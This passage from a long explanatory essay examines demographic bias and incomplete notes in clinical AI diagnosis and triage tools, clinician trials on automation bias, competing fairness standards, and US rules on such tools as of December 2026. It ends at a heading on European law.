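A model that ignored sex and age would diagnose less accurately. When van Aken and colleagues changed patients' recorded sex to male, BioBERT lowered its probability of urinary tract disorders, which is reasonable because anatomy makes urinary tract infections less common in men. All three models also predicted a higher risk of acute kidney failure for older patients, which is sensible too.

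How much such a fact should matter depends on what else the note contains. Suppose that among patients who arrive with a fever and no other clue, 20% of women and 8% of men have a urinary infection. Changing "woman" to "man" should then lower the probability by 12 points. Now suppose the note also reports a urine test that is positive in 90% of infected patients and 0.5% of others. Bayes' rule gives

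women: (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.005 × 0.80) = 97.8%

men: (0.90 × 0.08) / (0.90 × 0.08 + 0.005 × 0.92) = 94.0%.

The difference shrinks to about four points. A model that still lowered the probability by 12 points for men would give sex too much weight, even though it moved the probability in the right direction. None of the audits checks the size of the change against medical data in this way.

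Some differences between groups are partly real and partly a product of the records. Heart disease appears more often in the notes of men in MIMIC-III, and Zhang and colleagues point out that doctors underdiagnose it in women. A model that raises the probability for men may be learning a biological difference, a pattern of missed diagnoses in women, or both. PubMedBERT gave African American patients a higher probability of high blood pressure, which raises the same problem. The condition is more common among Black Americans, but a note usually includes the patient's blood pressure, which is better evidence than race.

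A patient's circumstances can also matter medically. In the children's triage study, Qwen raised the urgency in 33.0% of cases when the note mentioned concerns about safety at home and in 27.6% when an ambulance crew had called ahead. A triage nurse might do the same. A phrase about commercial insurance lowered the urgency in 18.5% of cases, with no medical reason for the change.

Several other effects have no medical support, including the lower predictions for transgender patients, the lower probability of many diagnoses for African American patients, and the lower urgency for women with chest pain. The tendency to rate Black patients as more urgent also has no medical support, and it makes other patients wait longer when the waiting room is full. It may seem harmless or even welcome because human triage staff have tended to give Black patients less urgent levels than similar White patients,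 but the model applies it to anyone labeled Black, including patients whose nurse judged them correctly.

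## What happens to patients when clinicians act on a wrong prediction?

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose the stay of the woman with heart failure had gone differently. She arrives at night, and the doctor on duty hears crackles in her lungs and thinks of heart failure. The doctor runs a diagnosis tool on her admission note. The tool gives heart failure a probability of only 12%, because it was trained on diagnosis codes that under-record the disease in women like her. It gives 60% to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease caused mainly by smoking, because the note mentions breathlessness and past smoking. She does not have COPD, but the doctor has nine other patients waiting and accepts the tool's answer.

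She needs a strong diuretic through a drip to clear the fluid from her lungs, and an ultrasound scan of her heart. Because the condition was missed, she gets neither until the next afternoon. Overnight her oxygen level falls, and she spends two days in intensive care.

The doctor prescribes her inhalers and steroids for a condition she doesn't have. Steroids make the body hold on to fluid, which strains a failing heart, and they raise blood sugar. A doctor who knew she was diabetic would have checked her sugar every few hours, but her diabetes is missing from the note, so nobody notices the rise until she is confused and dehydrated.

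The scan eventually shows the weak heart and her treatment changes, but nobody removes COPD from her record. The coder enters 496, the code for COPD, next to 428 for heart failure. When she comes back short of breath in the spring, the past medical history in her new note lists COPD as an established disease.

The doctor on the first night had enough evidence to reject the prediction. Several experiments have tested how often clinicians do so.

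### Clinicians shown biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine short cases of people hospitalized because they could not breathe well enough, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Some of the predictions they saw came from a standard AI model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants (226 of 457) also saw an image explaining each prediction.

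*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a paper on the economics and regulation of medical AI, reports that the clinicians in the trial were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Standard predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. The explanations did not reduce the harm, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial.

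The harm from a biased prediction was about 2.6 times the benefit of a good, explained one, and in a hospital the patients who benefited would not be the ones who were harmed. The clinicians worked from cases on a screen and could not examine the patient or wait for new test results. Doctors on a ward can do both, so they may catch more of these errors, but they are also interrupted more often.

### Wrong advice from an LLM

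*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors with 20 hours of training in the use and pitfalls of AI would recognize bad advice from an LLM. In the summer of 2025, 44 of these doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

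Doctors given sound AI recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations were flawed in three cases. If those three cases account for the whole difference, accuracy on them was about 29 percentage points lower. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice on those hard cases rather than from being misled. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it does not show that the flawed recommendations left doctors worse off than no AI at all.

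A later trial by the same method, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was again wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how accurate three other LLMs judged each recommendation to be. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's. Such a warning should work well against a planted error but less well against a missing diabetes diagnosis, because the other LLMs would be reading the same incomplete note.

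In some experiments, wrong AI advice does not mislead doctors. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an LLM gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% with correct explanations and fell by about 21% with wrong ones. Medical students seem to respond more like laypeople. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 111 students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain. Junior doctors write many admission notes, so the clinicians most easily misled by such tools may also be the ones who use them most.

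In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with AI help. In 560 assessments, the advice changed a right judgment to a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong one to a right one 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often the advice misled them, but it made their errors larger when it did.

#### Advice that seems to have support

Doctors who doubt a prediction will usually look for evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when they do. Forty-six physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 exam-style questions. After each answer, they saw an LLM's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

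The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the LLM, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign them at random, and wrong answers with plausible sources may belong to harder questions.

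An admission note with gaps can falsely support a wrong prediction in the same way. If the night-shift doctor rereads the woman's note to check the COPD prediction, the doctor will see that she smoked and is short of breath. If the doctor checks whether steroids are safe for her, the note will list no reason to avoid them. The doctor is reading the same note the tool used, so rereading it cannot reveal what it leaves out.

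#### Real admission records

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this situation because it tested whether LLMs could make diagnoses from real admission records. The researchers used the records of 158 patients with one of nine rare blood diseases at a hospital in Chengdu, China, and removed any statement of the diagnosis. The best of the seven LLMs, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, included the right disease among its ten suggestions for 70.3% of patients.

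The models did better when the admitting doctor had also been on the right track, with a correlation of 0.65 between the doctor's score and the rank at which the models placed the right disease. Some diseases are hard for everyone, which alone would produce such a correlation. But the admitting doctor also decides what to ask and write down, and a doctor on the wrong track will record fewer of the facts that point to other diseases. The records for the four diseases the models did worst on also contained the fewest diagnostic keywords. So a model that depends on a doctor's note is least useful as a second opinion when the doctor has misjudged the patient.

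Yu and colleagues then showed 28 physicians the suggestions of a later version, o1. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the suggestions did not include the right disease, the physicians often did not improve, and some did worse than before.

### How unequal accuracy becomes unequal harm

These trials mainly measured average accuracy, but a calculation can show what the averages imply for different groups. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases they had got wrong, and abandoned a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Suppose that doctors working alone are right about 70% of patients in both a well-documented and a poorly documented group, and that they respond to a tool at these rates in both. Suppose also that, because of gaps in notes and labels, the tool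 is right for 80% of the well-documented group and 60% of the poorly documented group.

| Per 1,000 patients | Well-documented group | Poorly documented group |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 240 | 180 |
| Errors the tool corrects | 154 | 116 |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 140 | 280 |
| Errors the tool causes | 50 | 99 |
| Right diagnoses, without and with the tool | 700 → 805 | 700 → 717 |

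Before the hospital bought the tool, the two groups received equally accurate diagnoses. Afterwards, their accuracy differed by nearly nine percentage points, although doctors treated the tool's advice the same way for every patient. Accuracy rose a little in both groups, so the average would look like a clear success. Doctors would do worse with the tool than without it in any group where it was right for fewer than about 56% of patients.

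The calculation assumes that the doctor and the tool make their mistakes independently, but the Chengdu records suggest that they are often wrong about the same patients. If so, the tool would correct fewer errors than the table shows and also cause fewer, and both would miss the disease in more patients.

### A tool that checks notes in Nairobi

The most rigorous evidence from real care concerns a tool that checks notes for errors as clinicians write them. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on GPT-4o. The clinics' notes are written by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. The tool reads each entry they make in the electronic record and shows a green, yellow or red light with advice.

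Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one success. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. Because she had recorded his high heart rate, the tool could display a yellow box prompting her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

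*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the Penda trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision support tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, missed diagnoses, emergency referrals and deaths. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

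Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This is the reduction in odds after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer. Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool. Some adjustment makes sense because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the tool's group and 24 to the other. But the evidence of benefit is weak because the direction of the effect depends on the adjustment. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

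The evidence that diagnoses improved is stronger. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier, larger study in the same network, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors. In both studies, reviewers judged the diagnoses from notes. Officers in the trial could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may be better wording. Reviewers also cannot see a symptom that nobody wrote down, and finding it requires examining the patient again. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) arranged this in two Nigerian clinics for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, with on-site physicians seeing the same patients and laboratory tests checking for common conditions.

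In Nairobi, failure to follow good advice was a bigger problem than automation bias. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since so few alerts were unsafe, most of those responses must have been failures to follow good advice in full. Half the advice in the laboratory trials was wrong, a far larger share than in these clinics, so the trials cannot show how often automation bias harms patients in practice.

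Officers with the tool classified 50% of patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool moved some patients out of the at-risk category because they already had diabetes. Since records often omit diabetes, the tool may also have found nothing in the note to prompt a warning, and so reassured officers about patients they would otherwise have flagged. Testing was rare in both groups, at 5% to 6% of those at risk.

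The trial found no sign that the effect varied by age, sex, condition or time of visit. The subgroups did not include income, language or ethnicity, the patient differences most closely linked to gaps in notes. The trial also did not study hospital admissions, and it excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilization.

### A triage tool in three emergency departments

A team that included the emergency physicians Andrew Taylor and Jeremiah Hinson evaluated an AI triage tool at three emergency departments in one US health system. The tool estimates a patient's risk of intensive care or death, of emergency surgery, and of admission, then recommends an urgency level to the nurse, who can overrule it. It does not predict diagnoses. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) lists its inputs as age, sex, vital signs, the complaint, how the patient arrived and active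 medical problems. The tool could therefore underestimate the risk of a patient whose past illnesses are recorded only at another hospital, although missing medical problems made only a small difference in Teeple's test of a similar model.

After the hospitals introduced the tool, the share of patients at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the tool's maker, attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. But they compared periods before and after its introduction between 2021 and 2023, when much else changed in emergency departments.

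Unlike the Nairobi trial, this evaluation produced a separate paper on equity, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). AI CERTs, a training company, reports that recall for severe illness rose by 7.7 points among Black patients and 2.4 points among White patients, which would narrow the gap between them by about five points. *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a Becker's Hospital Review invitation to a webinar by the researchers, also mentions greater accuracy for marginalized groups. Both accounts are secondhand and favorable, but an improvement in equity is plausible because nurses' judgments differ by race, and a tool trained on later outcomes, such as intensive care, can correct some of that difference.

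Few other triage tools have such data. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies and describe the equity findings as projections based on assumptions. Their own model suggests that AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms.

### How a prediction becomes training data

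The false COPD diagnosis can stay in the woman's record after she leaves the hospital. The doctor accepts the prediction and writes it in the note, and the coder assigns a code for it. Later clinicians copy the diagnosis into their own notes, and a later program finds it in her history. When the hospital retrains the program, her stay becomes an example of a breathless former smoker with COPD. A missed diagnosis can carry forward in the same way, but the records don't show it, because a patient whom nobody tests gets no code.

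Researchers have observed several steps of this loop separately. The Penda record system lets clinicians copy the tool's text into the note. Some AI-drafted clinic notes at Davis went into the record unedited. Clinicians copy or import most of the text in hospital progress notes, so a statement that enters a record tends to stay there. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that errors in realistic discharge notes misled 20 LLMs more often than the same kind of error in social media conversations.

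The evidence for the retraining step comes from simulation. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, the model reproduced about a third of the doctors' bias against Black patients. If that bias starts at 30 percentage points, the result of the next round depends on how doctors use the model.

- If doctors simply follow the model, the gap in treatment falls from 30 points to 10, and then to about 3 after retraining. The loop reduces the bias.
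- If doctors keep their own bias of 30 points and the model's gap adds to it, the gap grows to 40 points, then 43, and settles at 45, because 30 + 45/3 = 45. The loop makes the bias half as large again, but it does not grow without limit.

Real doctors would fall somewhere between the two, and a model that passed on more of the bias would raise the upper limit. The simulation concerned a treatment, and the loop may be harder to break for a diagnosis, because a patient who never gets tested provides no evidence that the model was wrong.

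*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four deployed clinical AI systems in which the systems' calibration worsened earlier and more consistently than their ranking of patients. A feedback loop could cause this, but so could changes in the patients, coding rules or treatments.

### Why it is hard to trace an injury to a note

Diagnostic errors injure many people even without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that these errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. A lawyer or safety officer who investigated the woman's two days in intensive care would see a familiar kind of mistake by a tired doctor, who signed the order for steroids.

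To trace the harm to the note, the investigator would need to learn about the diabetes, which is missing from the file under review. They would also need the tool's output from that night, which the hospital may not have kept, and would have to run the same version of the tool on a corrected note, though the supplier may have replaced that version. If the output changed, that would show only that the note caused the tool's error, since the doctor might have chosen steroids anyway. Bias is even harder to show from one case, because it requires a comparison with how the tool would have treated someone else. Many patients also never learn that a tool was involved, so they have no reason to complain about it.

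To detect harm in the Penda trial, research staff telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and independent physicians reviewed all 33 hospitalizations and deaths. The physicians attributed none to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

Errors are easier to find across many patients, provided that somebody eventually makes the diagnosis. *Behind the mask*, a paper on AI ethics in eye medicine, reports that when researchers checked a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, it had raised an alert for only 843 of 2,552 patients with confirmed sepsis. Of its 6,971 alerts, 88% were false. Clinicians must have recognized the disease in the other 1,709 patients without the tool's help, though perhaps later than they would have with an alert. The 2,552 confirmed cases exclude anyone whose sepsis neither the tool nor a clinician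 noticed.

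## When do unequal predictions count as discrimination, and what does the law require?

A hospital can count the patients whose disease its tool missed, as researchers did for the sepsis tool, and can do so separately for men and women or for Black and White patients. It will almost certainly find differences, and will then need a standard for deciding which are unfair. Researchers commonly use three standards, and a tool can rarely meet all of them.

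### Three standards of fairness

- Equal recall: the tool flags the same share of sick patients in every group.
- Equal meaning of an alert: the same share of flagged patients turn out to be sick in every group. In other words, precision is equal.
- No change when only identity changes: the tool passes a counterfactual test for race and sex.

In a hypothetical example, a disease affects 200 of 1,000 patients in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, the tool detects 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of the people without the disease.

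| Per 1,000 patients | Sicker group | Healthier group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Have the disease and get an alert | 160 | 80 |
| Do not have the disease and get an alert | 80 | 90 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% |

The tool has the same recall in both groups, but its alerts are correct two times in three for the sicker group and less than half the time for the healthier one. This happens because the healthier group has fewer sick patients to find and more healthy people who can trigger a false alarm, not because the model is faulty.

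The hospital could raise the alert threshold for the healthier group only. Suppose the tool then finds 60 of the 100 sick patients in that group and raises 30 false alarms. Precision is now 67% in both groups, but the tool misses 40 sick patients in the healthier group, up from 20.

Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If *p* is the share of a group that has the disease, then

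false-alarm rate = recall × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision.

If recall is 80% and precision is 67% in both groups, the false-alarm rate must be 10% in the sicker group and 4.4% in the healthier one. A tool could achieve this only by distinguishing sick from healthy people better in the healthier group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. Unless the groups have the same rate of disease or the predictions are perfect, a score cannot be calibrated in each group while also giving sick people the same average score in both groups and healthy people the same average score in both groups.

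The counterfactual standard conflicts with equal meaning too. Suppose the tool prints a probability beside each alert. If it prints the accurate figures, 67% for a flagged patient in the sicker group and 47% for one in the healthier group, then changing a patient's group changes the output, and the tool fails the counterfactual standard. If the tool does not use the group, it prints 59% for everyone it flags, since 240 of the 410 flagged patients are sick. That figure is too low for the sicker group and too high for the healthier one.

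Ignoring patients' identity doesn't guarantee equal recall either. If women's heart attack symptoms differ from men's, a tool that reads every note in the same way may miss a larger share of heart attacks in women.

The choice among these standards depends on what an alert leads to. An alert that prompts a doctor to consider heart failure and order an ultrasound does little harm when it is wrong, so a missed patient is the worse error and equal recall matters most. If the alert leads straight to a drug with serious side effects, its precision matters more. A hospital can easily equalize recall in a bad way, by missing more patients in the group that had higher recall. If it measures recall or precision against its own diagnosis codes, any bias in those codes will carry over into the result.

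### Should a model know the patient's race or sex?

The strongest case against using race in medical formulas starts with kidney function. Until 2021, the standard US formula gave a higher estimate for a Black patient than for anyone else with the same age, sex and blood test result. This made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier, so some qualified later for specialist care or the transplant list. The US transplant network has since required hospitals to restore the waiting time those patients lost. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones collected similar formulas from other specialties. They argued that race is a poor stand-in for biology, and that a formula can make the effects of unequal care look like biological differences.

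The main argument for including characteristics such as race in a model is accuracy. Charles Manski, John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani argued in 2023 that leaving out a characteristic that predicts disease makes predictions worse, and that members of disadvantaged groups are among those who then get the wrong care. A 2024 study of colorectal cancer by Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson gave another reason, which applies directly to incomplete notes. They found that family history, which doctors use to decide who needs screening, predicted the disease less well for Black patients, probably because it was less accurately recorded. A model that included race could give a blank family history less weight for Black patients, and it placed more of them in the high-risk group than a model without race did.

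Deleting mentions of race from notes also fails to hide a patient's race, as Adam and colleagues showed with nursing notes. A model's predictions can still depend on race after the word "Black" is removed, and an auditor will have more trouble detecting it.

Both sides can be right, depending on which data are missing. Including group membership as an input helps a model correct for past illnesses missing from a group's notes. But if the group's disease is missing from the labels, the same input leads the model to predict that its members are healthier than they are, as happened to group B in the earlier example. A hospital cannot tell from its own codes which of these situations it is in.

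Using sex as an input to a diagnostic model is less disputed than using race, because anatomy and hormones explain many of the differences between the sexes. The case for using race weakens whenever the note contains a direct measurement, such as a blood pressure reading.

### The rules as of December 2026

No US federal rule adopts any of the three standards or forbids using race or sex as an input. The rules mostly require someone to look for problems or disclose information.

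| Rule | Whom it binds | Duty on biased or incomplete data | Enforcer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals and others receiving federal health money | Identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and try to reduce the risk of discrimination | HHS Office for Civil Rights | In force; no well-known case |
| Federal certification of record software | Software makers | Disclose training data, known risks and validation | ONC and its certifying bodies | Ends December 28 |
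| Medical device law | Makers of software that counts as a device | Show safety and effectiveness | FDA | In force; exempts much decision support |
| Texas AI laws | Clinicians, developers and deployers | Review AI output, tell patients, do not discriminate on purpose | State attorney general | In force |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI and the hospitals that use it | Check data for bias and gaps | National authorities | Duties for medical devices not yet in effect |

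### The duty on US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programs. In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) issued a rule that added a provision on decision tools. The provision appears in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), part of the government's online code of regulations.

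The provision, section 92.210, prohibits a hospital from discriminating through its use of "patient care decision support tools". The hospital also has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the protected characteristics, and must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one it identifies. The prohibition took effect in July 2024, and hospitals had until May 1, 2025 to comply with the two duties.

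The rule's definition of a tool is wide enough to cover a paper checklist, so it certainly covers a model that predicts diagnoses from admission notes, and probably an LLM that the hospital licenses for its doctors. Almost every hospital has to comply. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the rule counted Medicare payments as federal financial assistance for the first time, so it applies to any provider that receives them.

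HHS did not specify what counts as "reasonable efforts". It listed factors its investigators may consider in the preamble to the rule, including the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A small rural hospital can therefore do less than a university hospital.

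#### What the characteristics cover

An admission note nearly always gives the patient's age and sex, so a tool that reads notes uses protected characteristics even if the hospital has deleted every mention of race. It is less clear whether a model that infers race from other words uses an input that "measures" race. If it doesn't, the duties to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination may not apply to that inference, but the general prohibition still would.

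The rule also defines other terms more broadly than everyday usage does. National origin includes a person's linguistic characteristics, so the rule protects patients who need an interpreter. Disability includes having a record of an impairment, so a psychiatric diagnosis may qualify. In the triage study by Jarrett and colleagues, a psychiatric history sometimes put the wrong patient first.

Income, insurance, housing and frequent emergency visits are not on the list, although the largest recall gaps in the model that Zhang and colleagues tested were between insurance groups. A hospital could use a tool that misses more disease in uninsured patients without breaking section 92.210, unless the rate of missed disease also differs by race, age or another listed characteristic. The section doesn't mention incomplete notes, and missing information matters under it only if it puts a protected group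 at a disadvantage.

Transgender patients lost explicit protection in October 2025, when a federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. HHS (2026) has confirmed that it cannot enforce those provisions but that the rest of the rule remains in force. The lower predictions that van Aken and colleagues found for transgender patients would now be hard to challenge under the rule.

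#### Enforcement

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at HHS investigates complaints and can require a hospital to remedy discrimination, including for former patients. If a hospital fails to provide information OCR requests, OCR can find it noncompliant for that reason and start proceedings to suspend its federal funds. Few hospitals could survive losing Medicare, so in practice OCR relies on negotiated settlements. OCR has not penalized a hospital over a predictive tool in any well-known case.

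### Does unintended discrimination count?

When a tool misses disease in one group, the cause is usually gaps in notes and codes rather than the developer's intent, so patients' legal protection depends largely on whether the law covers unintended harm. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a neutral practice with unequal effects.

The federal government has moved sharply away from treating unequal effects as discrimination based on race, color or national origin. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers these characteristics, and for decades agencies' regulations under it also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect. Only the government could enforce that prohibition after the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI (National Law Review). In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded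 its own effects-based provisions, arguing that they were in tension with both the statute and the Constitution (DOJ, 2025). HHS followed with a rule in July 2026. According to LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, HHS issued the rule without notice and comment and made it effective immediately.

The reason HHS gave in its announcement was that effects-based rules pressure hospitals to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. OCR will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when judging whether discrimination was intentional.

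The announcement does not mention decision support tools, and the July rule did not amend section 92.210. This leaves two plausible readings. A hospital's lawyer would argue that Section 1557 takes its prohibitions from Title VI and the other civil rights statutes, so a race claim over a tool now requires proof of intent. A patient's lawyer would answer that the duties to identify tools and reduce their risks do not mention intent, and that a hospital can breach them by doing nothing. The second reading fits the words of section 92.210 better, but an office that has given up disparate impact under Title VI is unlikely to push hard for it. The July change does not affect age, sex or disability.

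The same policy complicates the obvious fixes. A hospital that set a lower alert threshold for Black patients to equalize recall would be deliberately treating patients differently by race. It might defend this as medically necessary, but under the current administration it would probably face more legal risk than a hospital that did nothing about the gap.

### The transparency requirement that is about to end

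A hospital that wants to reduce a tool's risks needs to know which patients the developer trained it on. Since January 2025, hospitals have had a way to find out under a federal rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs.

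Under the 2025 requirement, makers of certified software that offers a predictive tool must make 31 facts about the tool available to users. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, these fall into nine categories and include measures of performance and a schedule for repeating validation or fairness checks. Others describe the training data, the intended patients and the known risks. The makers must also analyze and reduce the tool's risks, but these rules don't require them to fix biased data.

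In October 2026, ONC finalized a rule called HTI-5, which repeals these requirements for disclosures known as "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The repeal takes effect on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, but both versions remove the model card requirement.

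In the final text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it aims to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's more specific reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

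Most public comments opposed the repeal. Busy doctors will indeed not read a page about training data, but some comments pointed out that the cards' actual readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. In February, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) made a related objection, comparing the cards to nutrition labels and arguing that they show whether a system could produce biased conclusions, for example because of its training data. The repeal also weakens Section 92.210, the rule that ONC pointed to as a substitute. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what the developer has told them.

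### When the software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates makers of medical devices, which include some software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that uses information about the patient to give recommendations to a health professional and does not analyze medical images or signals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

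An admission-note tool easily meets the conditions about inputs and users, but the condition about independent review is harder to meet. A fine-tuned encoder that outputs only a 12% probability of heart failure gives a doctor no basis to review, so it probably counts as a device. An LLM that lists possible diagnoses with supporting passages from the note has a better claim to the exemption, although its stated reasons may not be the real ones, as Wang and colleagues found in triage.

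The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It had previously treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a set of options, as a device. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Since 2022, the guidance has also recommended that exempt software alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. This is the closest any US federal document comes to addressing gaps in a note, but the guidance is not binding, and software can flag a blank field more easily than an illness that nobody wrote down.

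Makers of software that does count as a device generally need FDA authorization to sell it. In 2024 the agency authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that makers of AI devices report performance separately by characteristics such as age, sex and race. General LLMs are harder to regulate, because a maker cannot list in advance everything a doctor might ask. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the risks and promise of these systems for patient care. The agency has yet to set rules for them.

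### State laws

The Section 1557 rule leaves states free to give patients more protection, and so far most have asked for disclosure. Two Texas laws apply to diagnosis. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review its output and tell patients they are using it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, disparate impact alone does not prove intent, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

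Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further, requiring companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about health care and other services. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

State attorneys general have come closer to enforcement than the federal government has. In 2022, California's attorney general wrote to the heads of 30 hospitals to ask what they were doing about racial bias in their decision tools. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a company whose AI summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely the AI made things up. The Texas case rested on ordinary consumer protection law and concerned accuracy, not bias.

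### The European Union

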